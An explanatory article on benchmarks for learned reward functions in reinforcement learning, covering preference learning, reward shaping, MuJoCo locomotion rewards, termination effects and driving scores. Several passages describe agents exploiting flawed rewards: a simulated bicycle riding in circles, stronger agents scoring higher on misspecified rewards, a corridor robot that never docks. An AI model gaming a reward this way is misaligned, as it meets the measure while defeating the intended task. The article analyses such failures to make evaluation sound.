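# Evaluation benchmarks for learned reward functions in reinforcement learning

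## What a learned reward function is and how it is tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is the rule that gives a number to each step of the agent's behaviour. In the textbook setting, a person writes this rule by hand. In reward learning, an algorithm infers it from human examples or judgements. More recently, language models have begun to write reward functions as program code. Researchers mostly test both kinds of reward function in simulation, on tasks that already have one. They hide the existing reward function, let the method produce a substitute, train an agent on the substitute, and measure how well the agent does by the hidden one.

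Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that research environments usually come with a reward, while many real applications have none, or none that is easy to specify. A simulator can compute the distance between a gripper and a cup from their positions, but positions are not enough to judge cleanliness, an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems.

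### States, actions, policies and returns

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, with a charging dock in cell 3. The state is the cell the robot is in. Its actions are a step left and a step right (a wall blocks the step left from cell 0, so the robot stays there). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin". The reward is 1 for the step that enters the dock and 0 for every other step. An episode is a single run of the task, and it ends when the robot docks.

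Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and the discounted sum over the episode is the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 0 and walks straight to the dock has a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If it bumps into the wall once before setting off, the return is 0.9³ = 0.729. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, which here means always going right.

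A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads to the next state, the starting states, the discount and the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) treats reward learning as the case where every part is specified except the reward.

### Where a learned reward comes from

A reward generator is any procedure that outputs a reward function. The oldest kind works from demonstrations. An expert performs the task, and the algorithm looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. Many rewards satisfy this condition (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal), so these methods need another assumption to choose among them. A common one is that the probability of the expert following a course of action rises exponentially with its total reward.

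Other generators work from preference comparisons. A person watches two short clips of behaviour, σ₁ and σ₂, and picks the better one. The standard way to connect such choices with a reward *r* is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r\right) + \exp\left(\sum_{\sigma_2} r\right)}$$

If the first clip has one more unit of total reward than the second, the model predicts that people will pick it 73% of the time. The algorithm adjusts *r*, usually a neural network, to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

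People can also assign numerical rewards directly to states or steps. This is laborious, and *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies which states to label when people can label only some of them. Finally, a language model can write the reward as code. In *Eureka* (2023), the model receives a task description and the environment's source code, then proposes a batch of candidate reward programs. A fitness function for the task scores each candidate, the best one goes back into the prompt with its score, and the cycle repeats.

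### The standard test

The usual procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a simulated task that comes with a reward function. This is the ground-truth reward.
2. Withhold it from the reward generator.
3. Supply the feedback that the generator needs. People can give it, but often a program stands in for them: a simulated teacher works out the ground-truth reward of two clips and answers the preference query from that.
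4. Train a policy on whatever reward function the generator produces.
5. Run the policy for many episodes and add up the ground-truth reward in each, generally without the discount. The average is the policy's task return. Where a task has a yes-or-no goal, researchers also report the success rate, the share of episodes that meet it.

This is return-based evaluation. Gleave and colleagues call it the "rollout method" and trace it back to the earliest work on learning from demonstrations.

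*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example of steps 3 and 4. Its simulated teacher draws its answers at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, using the ground-truth reward, so it makes mistakes, most often when two clips have nearly equal reward. In each round, the current policy, which is random at first, produces clips, the teacher compares pairs of them, the algorithm refits the reward to the answers, and the policy trains further on the revised reward.

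Researchers can score either of two policies. The obvious choice is the co-trained policy, which learned alongside the reward function and which McKinney and colleagues call the sampler. The alternative is to freeze the finished reward function and train a new policy on it from a random start. This is the retrained policy (their "relearner"). The co-trained policy learned from a long series of provisional reward functions, each fitted to clips of its behaviour at the time, whereas the retrained policy learns only from the final version.

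According to McKinney and colleagues, earlier work mostly reported results for the policy trained alongside the reward function. They object that if only that policy behaves well, the method has learned a policy and used the reward function only as an aid to training. They concede that this may not matter to someone who wants just one working policy in one fixed environment. It does matter to anyone who plans to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different agent. *DrS* (2024), a paper on reusable rewards for tasks with several stages, assumes that the reward will be reused. Its main tests train new agents from scratch, and it describes the policy left over from the reward-learning phase as a "byproduct".

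The extent to which step 2 withholds the ground truth also varies. A preference learner gets only limited information about it, through comparisons. The search in *Eureka* runs the task's fitness function on every candidate and keeps the best one, so the measure of success has already helped to select the reward before anyone reports a final result. *Which Rewards Matter?* allows intermediate access through an optional training phase, in which an evaluator reveals the expected true return of a whole policy but never the reward of a single state. Two generators with equal task returns may have had very unequal access to the ground truth, so a fair comparison has to account for that access.

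These tests are run in simulation mainly because step 5 needs a ground-truth reward, which Gleave and colleagues note is rarely available outside benchmarks. Simulation also makes it easier to repeat experiments, which matters because training results vary from run to run. For each setting in their main experiment, McKinney and colleagues learned the reward ten times and trained five new policies on each result. Few laboratories could attempt those fifty training runs with physical robots. A half-trained policy can also crash a simulated car repeatedly without physical damage. Even in simulation, though, policy training can take too many resources. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) skips it for that reason and instead measures how similarly the learned and true rewards rank a set of recorded trajectories.

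### What a single score mixes together

A task return depends on the quality of the learned reward, the strength of the learning algorithm, and the environment. Its meaning to a user also depends on how well the ground-truth reward fits what people want.

A low score may mean that the learned reward is bad, or that the algorithm failed to optimise a good one, which Gleave and colleagues count as a false negative. One sensible control is to train the same algorithm on the ground-truth reward. If that policy also does badly, the low score is weak evidence against the learned reward. A less capable algorithm can also make a flawed reward look good, because it never finds the flaw. McKinney and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues with deliberately misspecified, hand-designed rewards, in which more capable agents sometimes scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true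 one. So a good result with one algorithm may not hold for a stronger one.

A high score can also mislead because it may depend on only part of the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C, for a user who likes A best and C least. A learned reward that ranks A first, then C, then B sends the agent to A, so it gets a perfect score. If A is then closed off, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state. Testing in the original environment could not have exposed the mistake, because the ranking of B and C had no effect on where the agent went. Gleave and colleagues also give the extreme case of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies have the same expected return there, so every reward function ties. Chance in the environment also adds noise to the scores, and Yu and colleagues list it with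 the choice of algorithm as a reason policy performance may not reflect the reward alone.

The ground-truth reward is itself hand-designed. Yu and colleagues give the example of a standard simulated walker, whose reward combines a term for survival, a term for forward movement and a penalty for control effort. It has no term for how the walk looks. If real people supply the feedback and prefer a natural gait, a generator that captures their preference faithfully may score lower as a result. This conflict cannot arise with a simulated teacher, because its preferences are defined by the ground-truth reward. But the experiment then measures how well a method recovers a formula from answers computed with that formula, and does not test whether the result fits what people want.

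### When two different rewards are equivalent

Directly comparing a learned reward function's values with the true ones fails to show whether the two rank policies the same way, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand changes its values greatly but leaves the ordering of policies the same. A tiny multiple of a reward function and the negative of that multiple are almost identical numerically, yet they rank all policies in opposite order.

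Scaling by a positive constant is one of two harmless changes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established the other, potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s), the potential, to each state. Then add to the reward of every step the discounted potential of the state it enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent in this sense if, for some λ > 0 and some Φ, every step satisfies

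$$R_2 = \lambda R_1 + \gamma\,\Phi(\text{state entered}) - \Phi(\text{state left}).$$

The optimal policies do not change because the added terms cancel along the way. Entering a state adds its potential and leaving it on the next step subtracts the same amount, with matching discounts. Over an episode of T steps all that remains is

$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

In an endless task with bounded potentials, the first term goes to zero. In a task that ends, designers set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the agent's starting state and not on its actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the potential as a credit that each state holds, with every policy that starts in state s losing exactly Φ(s).

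Suppose the four cells of the corridor have potentials 1, 2, 3 and 0. The rewards for the steps of the direct walk change from 0, 0 and 1 to 0.8, 0.7 and −2, and the return drops from 0.81 to −0.19. For the robot that hits the wall first, the return drops from 0.729 to −0.271. Both returns fall by 1, the potential of cell 0, so the direct walk is still ahead by 0.081. The shortest way to the dock remains the optimal policy, even though the new rewards, read step by step, appear to penalize docking heavily.

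Bonuses that look more natural can make the wrong behaviour optimal. If the robot receives an extra 0.5 for each step to the right and no penalty for steps to the left, walking directly to the dock returns about 2.17, while shuttling between cells 0 and 1 forever returns 2.63, so the best policy never docks. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classic example, a simulated bicycle from 1998 that received rewards for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. Even a constant bonus can cause this problem when episodes can end. Adding 0.2 to every step in the corridor makes staying away from the dock forever (return 2) better than walking to it (1.35). In a task without end, the same constant would be harmless because a suitable constant potential produces it.

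Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change to the reward can change the optimal policy in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. These results concern which policy is optimal and reveal little about how fast an algorithm learns it. Bahrpeyma reports that, for one simple family of algorithms, shaping amounts to using the potentials as the learner's initial estimates of each state's value. Good initial estimates give the learner a head start, but the benefit varies in practice. On a simulated humanoid, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, though it tolerated changes of scale better than ordinary shaping terms. Policies trained on two equivalent rewards can therefore earn different task returns when training stops at a fixed number of steps.

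Equivalence also affects what a reward-learning method can be expected to recover. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of feedback reveals given unlimited data. Comparisons of arbitrary clips determine the reward of every possible step if their errors follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, whereas comparisons without errors reveal only the order of the clips. This is because the frequency of errors shows the size of the reward gap between two clips. Demonstrations by an optimal expert are compatible with far more reward functions, so a method can work correctly and still learn a reward that looks nothing like the ground truth.

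A further ambiguity depends on the environment. Suppose the corridor floor is wet, and a step to the right from cell 1 succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 1,000 for success and −998 for slipping, so swapping one for the other changes no policy's expected return. On a dry floor the step always succeeds, so the first reward gives 1 and the second gives 1,000. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the feedback doesn't resolve this ambiguity, the learned reward can take any expected value for actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment. Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any such change of dynamics. Task return measured on the wet floor cannot show whether a learned reward differs from the true one by potential shaping or by how it divides reward between outcomes.

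## Continuous-control tasks and what their scores measure

Most published experiments use simulated robots. At each step, the agent sets a torque, or twisting force, for every motorised joint. Researchers call these tasks continuous control because each torque can take any value within a range. Many of the tasks run on MuJoCo, a physics engine for jointed bodies that touch the ground or other objects.

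Several of the most common tasks date from the first release of Gym, OpenAI's library of environments, in 2016. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit organisation, maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium. Its standard interface, described in *Gymnasium* (2024), lets researchers combine different learning algorithms with different environments. The interface also makes reward experiments easy to set up, because a few lines of code can replace the environment's reward with a learned one at each step.

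The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the robot models in these tasks to around 2012 and describes them as unrealistic compared with actual robots. It also reports that good learning algorithms, such as TD3 and SAC, now solve even the hardest of the tasks. A low score is therefore easier to attribute to the learned reward, but success with such a simple robot is weak evidence that the method would work on a real one.

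The table lists the main tasks. In the formulas, *v* is forward speed in metres per second and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torques. A dense reward gives credit for partial progress, while a sparse reward is zero until the agent meets the goal. "Reward code" means a reward program written by a language model.

| Task or suite | Body | Ground-truth reward per step | Episode end | Usual score | Reward generators tested on it |
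|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner in a flat plane, 6 torques | v − 0.1‖a‖² | 1,000 steps | Return | Demonstrations, preferences |
| Hopper | One-legged robot in a flat plane, 3 torques | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | Fall or 1,000 steps | Return | Demonstrations, preferences, reward code |
| Walker2d | Hopper with a second leg, 6 torques | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | Fall or 1,000 steps | Return | Demonstrations, preferences |
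| Ant | Four-legged robot, 8 torques | 1 + v − 0.5‖a‖² − contact cost | Torso too low or too high, or 1,000 steps | Return | Demonstrations, preferences, reward code |
| Humanoid | Body with arms and legs, 17 torques | 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − contact cost | Torso too low or too high, or 1,000 steps | Return | Demonstrations |
| Reacher | Arm with two joints, 2 torques | −(distance to target) − 0.1‖a‖² | 50 steps | Return | Demonstrations, preferences |
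| PointMaze | Ball, 2 pushing forces | Dense: −(distance to goal). Sparse: positive only at the goal | Step limit | Return or success rate | Demonstrations, preferences |
| DeepMind Control Suite | Many, from a pendulum to a humanoid | Between 0 and 1 | 1,000 steps | Return, 0 to 1,000 | Preferences |
| Meta-World | Robot arm, 50 tasks | Dense, different for each task | Step limit | Success rate | Preferences, reward code |
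| ManiSkill | Mostly robot arms | Dense or sparse, different for each task | Step limit, or success in some settings | Success rate | Demonstrations and stage labels (*DrS*), reward code |
| HumanoidBench | Humanoid with two dexterous hands | Different for each task | Different for each task | Return | Its authors used it to compare learning algorithms |
| Isaac Gym, Isaac Lab | Hands, arms and legged robots | Dense, different for each task | Failure or step limit | Success rate or a task-specific measure | Reward code (*Eureka*) |

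*HumanoidBench* (2024) simulates the Unitree H1, a commercial robot, so its humanoid is much closer to real hardware than Gymnasium's. Isaac Gym and its successor Isaac Lab are Nvidia simulators that run thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. This speed matters for a method like *Eureka*, which must train a policy for every candidate reward.

### What the locomotion rewards count

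The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* describes a robot with nine body parts that has to run to the right as fast as possible. Its reward is

$$r = \frac{x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}}}{\Delta t} - 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert^2,$$

where *x* is the horizontal position and Δt, the length of a step, is 0.05 seconds. The fraction is therefore the average speed during the step. Suppose the cheetah runs at 5 metres per second with all six torques at 0.5. The squared torques add up to 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the control cost is 0.15 and the reward is 4.85. Over 1,000 steps the return is 4,850.

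The reward formula has no term for posture, and the episode never ends early, so a cheetah that slides on its back at the same speed with the same torques also scores 4,850.

The HalfCheetah reward is easy to learn. The agent observes 17 numbers, including its forward velocity. A reward network that receives these numbers and the torques can approximate the reward with little more than a positive weight on the velocity and a small penalty on the torques. The match is not exact because the reward uses the average speed over the step. A high score on HalfCheetah shows that a generator can find one strong signal among 17 inputs, but it is poor evidence that the generator could learn a reward that requires several conditions to hold at once.

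The Hopper gets a constant bonus for staying up. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the reward while the robot is "healthy" is

$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2.$$

The robot is healthy while its torso stays above a height of 0.7 and tilts by less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and the rest of its state contains no extreme values. The episode ends as soon as the robot stops being healthy.

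A hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps collects a survival bonus of 1,000, minus at most 3 points for torque. A hopper that runs at 3 metres per second and falls after 250 steps, having covered six metres in two seconds, gets 4 points a step and also totals about 1,000. So a learned reward that produces balance without movement can have the same task return as one that produces a short sprint. Reporting the average episode length next to the return would distinguish the two.

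Gymnasium lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for the Hopper task. The hopper has to stay up for the full episode and average 2.8 metres per second to reach it.

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* gives the same formula for Walker2d but lets the torso tilt by up to one radian, about 57 degrees, so a forward lean that ends a Hopper episode may not end a Walker2d episode.

In the Humanoid task, the survival bonus dominates the score. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* sets it at 5 per step and multiplies forward speed by 1.25. Suppose a policy trained on the ground-truth reward walks at 1 metre per second and one trained on a learned reward moves at 0.4. Leaving out the torque and contact costs, their returns over 1,000 steps are 6,250 and 5,500, so the second policy scores 88% as much as the first. Standing still would earn 5,000, and subtracting that from both returns lowers the figure to 40%.

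The Ant has the opposite problem, since its control cost can exceed its bonus. With the weight of 0.5 in the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, half torque at all eight joints gives a control cost of 1 point per step, which cancels the bonus. Torques drawn uniformly at random average about 1.33 points per step. An untrained ant that applies random torques without getting anywhere therefore loses about a third of a point per step on average, and would score higher if its episode ended sooner.

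Returns on these tasks have no common unit. The speed term adds up to the distance covered divided by the duration of a time step, so one point represents 5 centimetres in HalfCheetah and 8 millimetres in Hopper. An average of raw returns across the tasks mostly reflects whichever task has the largest returns.

Scores also depend on the version of the task, so a new generator's score is comparable to a published one only if both come from the same version. Humanoid-v4 had a bug that set the contact cost to zero, which v5 fixed. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, one foot had about half the friction of the other. Versions before v5 also gave the survival bonus on unhealthy steps. Under the default rules, this adds at most one bonus per episode, but the Farama Foundation reports faster learning after the fix.

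### A common scale in the Control Suite

The DeepMind Control Suite avoids the problem of units by scoring all its benchmark tasks on the same scale. The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so every return lies between 0 and 1,000 (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, *dm_control*, 2020).

Designers build most of these rewards from a function called `tolerance`, which takes a quantity, such as the height of the torso, and a target range. It returns 1 inside the range and 0 outside, or, with an optional margin, a value that falls smoothly as the quantity moves away from the range. Designers can combine several conditions by averaging or multiplying their values, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. If a robot scores 1 for height and 0.2 for speed, the average is 0.6 but the product is 0.2, because a product is high only when both values are high.

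The suite's cheetah has a simpler rule:

$$r = \max\left(0, \min\left(\frac{v}{10}, 1\right)\right).$$

At 5 metres per second the reward is 0.5, and the return is 500. Posture doesn't affect the reward either. But this rule and the Gymnasium rule can rank the same behaviour differently. The Control Suite's reward stops rising at 10 metres per second, while Gymnasium's has no ceiling. Running backwards earns the same 0 as standing still in the Control Suite, but less than standing still in Gymnasium.

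With a shared scale, researchers can plot all tasks on the same axis and average their scores, but equal scores on different tasks don't mean equal skill. The pendulum task gives a reward of 1 when the pole is within 30 degrees of vertical and 0 otherwise, so a score of 500 means the pole was up for half the episode. On the cheetah task, 500 can mean a steady run at half the target speed.

The highest achievable score also differs between tasks. Tassa and colleagues are confident that scores below 800 are sub-optimal, although a perfect 1,000 is usually unattainable. Yet Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, put the best results they knew of on the suite's Hopper at roughly 500. A learned reward that leads to a score of 450 on that task has done about as well as the learning algorithms of the time allowed. Scores from learned rewards are therefore better compared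 with the control run on the ground-truth reward than with 1,000.

Tassa and colleagues also ran a variety of learning agents on each task and revised it until the physics was stable, the agents could not exploit it, and at least one agent solved the task correctly. These agents trained on the suite's own rewards. A learned reward can be high for quite different behaviour, including behaviour that exploits a flaw in the physics that the original agents had no reason to find. The check therefore gives less assurance when the tasks are used to test learned rewards than when they are used to test learning algorithms.

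Other benchmarks reuse these rewards. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* takes its standing height of 1.4 and its target speeds of 1 and 10 from the Control Suite. A generator that does well on both humanoids has succeeded in two simulators, but on nearly the same objective.

### Return and success rate

A dense return gives credit for coming close, and a success rate doesn't. The two can rank policies in opposite orders.

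In the Farama Foundation's *Reacher*, one policy can earn a higher return than another but succeed less often. The reward is minus the distance from the arm's fingertip to a target, minus a small torque cost, and an episode lasts 50 steps. For simplicity, this example ignores the torque cost and the time the arm takes to move. Policy A stops 1 centimetre from the target in half of its episodes and 20 centimetres away in the rest, so its average distance is 10.5 centimetres and its average return is −5.25. Policy B always stops 10 centimetres away, which gives it a higher return of −5. But if success means getting within 2 centimetres, A succeeds half the time and B never does.

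In PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball towards a goal, failure can produce a higher return than success. The Farama Foundation's *Point Maze* provides data with both a sparse and a dense reward. The foundation's *Open-Dense*, a dataset from an arena without inner walls, defines the dense reward as minus the straight-line distance to the goal. When the ball reaches the goal, a new one appears at a random place. A ball that stops just short of the first goal therefore receives a small penalty at each step, while one that arrives gets a new goal, usually further away, and receives larger penalties on the way there. The ball that never arrives gets the higher return, although it would rank last by number of goals reached. Walls add another difficulty, because the way round a wall may lead away from the goal for a while.

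Robot-arm benchmarks such as Meta-World and ManiSkill mostly report success rates, because tasks like opening a drawer have a clear yes-or-no test and points from a hand-written dense reward would mean little to a reader. But in a typical preference experiment on Meta-World, the simulated teacher still compares clips by their dense reward, while the researcher reports the success rate. If the dense reward gives a lot of credit for holding the gripper near the handle, a method could learn that reward perfectly and still produce a policy that leaves the drawer shut. A low success rate might therefore result from the benchmark's own reward. Researchers can check for this by training a policy directly on the dense reward and measuring its success rate.

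Success rates don't measure how quickly or safely an arm completes a task. An arm that opens a drawer in 40 steps and one that takes 400 both count as successes, and so does an arm that slams into the cabinet on the way. The rate can also depend on how success is defined. Some researchers count an episode as a success if the goal test passes at any step, others only if it passes at the last one. An arm that knocks a block across its target succeeds only under the first definition.

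Success rates are also noisy when there are few test episodes. With 20 episodes and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so two equally good generators could easily differ by 10 points.

### What the end of an episode gives away

Researchers who withhold the ground-truth reward usually leave the rest of the environment unchanged, including the rule for ending an episode. In Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, this rule encodes part of the task, because episodes end when the robot falls or its torso leaves the permitted range.

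When an episode ends because the agent falls, it can collect no more reward, so it learns to value the fallen state at zero. But when an episode reaches its time limit, a correctly written algorithm estimates the future reward as though the run had continued. Tassa and colleagues' software distinguishes the two cases by the discount on the last step, which is 0 for a true ending and 1 for a time limit.

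A constant reward of 1 per step contains no information about the Hopper task, but an agent trained on it can still learn to balance because the episode ends when the hopper falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, a hopper that falls after 50 steps has a discounted return of about 39.5, while one that never falls approaches 100, so the best policy is to stay up. The ground-truth reward then counts this balancing as task performance, with the survival bonus alone adding 1,000 to the score over a full episode. On the Humanoid, the bonus adds 5,000.

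A reward that is always negative has the opposite effect. With a reward of −1 per step, the hopper does best by falling over immediately. A negative constant helps in tasks that end at success, such as the corridor from the previous section, which ends when the robot docks. With the same reward and a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the dock returns −2.71, while staying away forever returns −10. The robot therefore learns the shortest route without any information about the reward for docking.

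Preference learning has this problem because comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant offset in the reward. Adding the same number to every step's reward raises both clips' totals equally and leaves the Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. Two learned rewards for the Hopper, *1 + v* and *v − 5*, therefore fit such comparisons equally well. They would lead to the same behaviour in HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length, but not in Hopper, where falling ends the episode. Under *v − 5*, a hopper that runs at 3 metres per second loses 2 points a step, or 2,000 over a full episode, while one that falls within 25 steps without moving forward loses only 125. Whether the robot learns to hop can therefore depend on an offset that the comparisons don't determine.

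A language model that writes reward code may get the information more directly. If the source code in its prompt includes the termination rule, the prompt contains the height and angle at which the designers consider the robot to have fallen.

Voelcker and colleagues studied how termination affects DIAYN, an algorithm that learns a set of skills without any task reward. DIAYN rewards the agent for making it easy for a classifier to identify the current skill from the robot's state. In the original DIAYN work, the robot learned a variety of dynamic movements on the Gym Hopper, which used early termination. Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Control Suite's Hopper, which doesn't terminate. In almost all the skills they looked at, the robot moved into a pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and held it. Distinct poses are easy for the classifier to tell apart, and without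 termination the robot isn't penalised for lying on the ground in one. They conclude that DIAYN works as intended partly because of early termination.

The experiment doesn't isolate termination, since the two Hoppers also have different bodies. Running DIAYN on the Gym Hopper with termination switched off would have been a cleaner test. The result still fits the calculation above, because much of what looks like learned skill can come from a rule that stops the episode when the robot falls.

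Researchers can deal with the leak in two simple ways. They can train a policy on a constant reward and report its task return next to the others, to show how much of the score comes from surviving. Or they can use fixed-length episodes. HalfCheetah and the Control Suite's benchmark tasks already have them, and Gymnasium has a setting that turns off early termination in Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. With termination off, a robot that falls has to get up or lie there for the rest of the episode, which makes the task harder for some algorithms.

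### Two tasks called Hopper

Researchers who report a result on Hopper usually mean it as evidence about something broader, such as legged movement. Voelcker and colleagues tested whether such a result carries over even to another version of Hopper. They argue that an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should also do well on other environments with a similar objective. The Gym and Control Suite versions of Hopper look like an easy case, because both use MuJoCo and feature a one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling.

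The Control Suite's Hopper differs from Gym's in several ways. Its torso has an extra link, which adds a joint to control. Its reward lies between 0 and 1. Its episodes continue after a fall, but the robot gets no reward while it is down. The starting position may matter as much as these differences. According to the documentation, the Gym Hopper starts almost upright, so it can stand immediately, whereas the Control Suite's starts in a random configuration and may have to get up before it can hop.

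Voelcker and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning algorithms on three versions of the Hopper task: Gym's, Gym's without early termination, and the Control Suite's. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. The researchers kept the published settings for every environment and averaged the results over 30 random seeds.

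MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better on the standard Gym version, but they got no reward on the Control Suite version, where SAC also did poorly. Someone choosing an algorithm would have reached opposite conclusions from the two benchmarks.

Results on the modified Gym Hopper mostly rule out early termination as the cause of ALM's collapse on the Control Suite. Without termination, SAC and ALM got returns similar to before, and only MBPO had trouble. The extra joint, the bounded reward and the random starting position are other possible causes, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

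The comparison may be unfair to MBPO and ALM, because their developers used the Gym version and chose settings that worked there. Voelcker and colleagues tried moderate tuning on the Control Suite, without success. They also point out that TD-MPC2, another algorithm that learns a model, does well on the Control Suite's Hopper, so the failure doesn't extend to model-based methods in general. One could also argue that environments with different bodies and observations are different tasks. Voelcker and colleagues respond that such details should not matter this much if the benchmarks stand for the same skill. That seems right as a criticism of how researchers describe their results, even if nobody should expect identical scores. The study covers only one robot, and leaves open whether results differ as much between the two suites' cheetahs, walkers or humanoids.

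The study tested learning algorithms, not reward generators. But if a researcher had used MBPO or ALM to test a learned reward on the Control Suite's Hopper, even a perfect copy of the ground-truth reward would have scored zero.

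## Driving tasks and what their scores leave out

Driving tasks have no universally accepted ground-truth reward. People want a car to arrive quickly, hit nothing, obey the law and keep its passengers comfortable, but they haven't agreed on how to weigh these goals against each other. In small simulators, researchers testing reward generators choose the weights themselves and treat the result as the ground truth. In larger ones, they mostly do without a ground-truth reward and judge the trained policy by its success rate, a leaderboard formula or its race results.

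### Small simulators with known weights

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues developed a method that picks each preference query so that the answer rules out as many candidate rewards as possible. They tested it on a small driving simulation that later papers reuse under the name Driver.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one version. The agent steers and accelerates a car on a three-lane highway. The only traffic is a second car, which moves from the right lane to the middle one on a fixed path, whatever the agent does. A drive lasts 50 time steps, and a policy consists of just five actions, each held for ten steps. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the state:

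$$r(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + w_3 f_3(s) + w_4 f_4(s) + \text{constant}.$$

The features measure the distance to the nearest lane centre, the deviation from a target speed, the heading, and the closeness of the other car.

Since the features are given, a method only has to find the weights, and researchers can compare these with the true weights without training a policy. A convenient measure is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. It equals 1 when one vector is a positive multiple of the other, so harmless changes of scale don't affect it.

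A learned reward can have a high cosine with the true reward despite a serious error. *QuickLAP* (2025) learns from a driver's words and actions in a similar simulator with traffic cones and puddles. In its fullest scenarios, the true weights are 5 for speed, 2.5 for lane position, 20 for staying on the road, 40 for cones, 50 for other cars and 3 for puddles. A learned reward that matched these weights but left speed at zero would have a cosine of 0.997 with the true reward, yet it would give the car no reason to keep to any particular speed. The large weights for cones and other cars largely determine the cosine, but a weight's effect on behaviour also depends on how much its feature varies during a drive.

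The true weights need not describe sensible driving either. *Information Directed Reward Learning* draws them at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half of its ground-truth rewards give credit for being close to the other car. This is a fair test of whether a method can recover arbitrary weights, but it would put a language model at a disadvantage because its prior information about good driving would be wrong half the time.

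The features may also be too few. If a person cares about something that no feature measures, there are no correct weights to recover. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) uses the same simulation with similar hand-coded features, which are enough to produce a reasonable drive. The paper suggests that they may not be enough to tell driving styles apart, and it trains a neural network to learn a further feature from preferences.

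Driving tasks with heavier traffic usually have simpler controls. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the agent drives on a crowded highway with the same five commands as the popular simulator highway-env: shift left, shift right, faster, slower and idle. Each task is a different set of preferences about lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance. The simulated teacher is a neural network with access to these preferences, so any mistakes it makes enter the feedback. The paper plots the task score against the number of queries, which is useful because human answers are the expensive part of preference learning.

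### How CARLA scores a drive

CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving, with other cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and changeable weather. Agents can control the steering, throttle and brake directly, or choose a target point and speed and leave the rest to a conventional controller. On the project's public leaderboard, an agent follows set routes through situations such as merges, roundabouts and approaching emergency vehicles.

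CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current driving score for one route as

$$\text{score} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where *R* is the percentage of the route completed, *n* counts the infractions of each type and *c* is the coefficient for that type. The coefficients are 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a fixed object. Running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle counts 0.4, and running a stop sign 0.25. There are also penalties for getting stuck in a scenario and for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic. Distance driven off the road earns nothing.

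Suppose a car completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. The penalties add up to 1.1, so the score is 80 / (1 + 1.1), or 38.1. Without the collision, it would be 80 / (1 + 0.4), or 57.1.

The formula combines progress and collisions into one score, so a car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without an infraction. Each additional collision lowers the score by less than the one before, which makes the score least sensitive to collisions among the cars that have the most. On a completed route, the first vehicle collision lowers the score by 41 points, the second by 17 and the fifth by 4.

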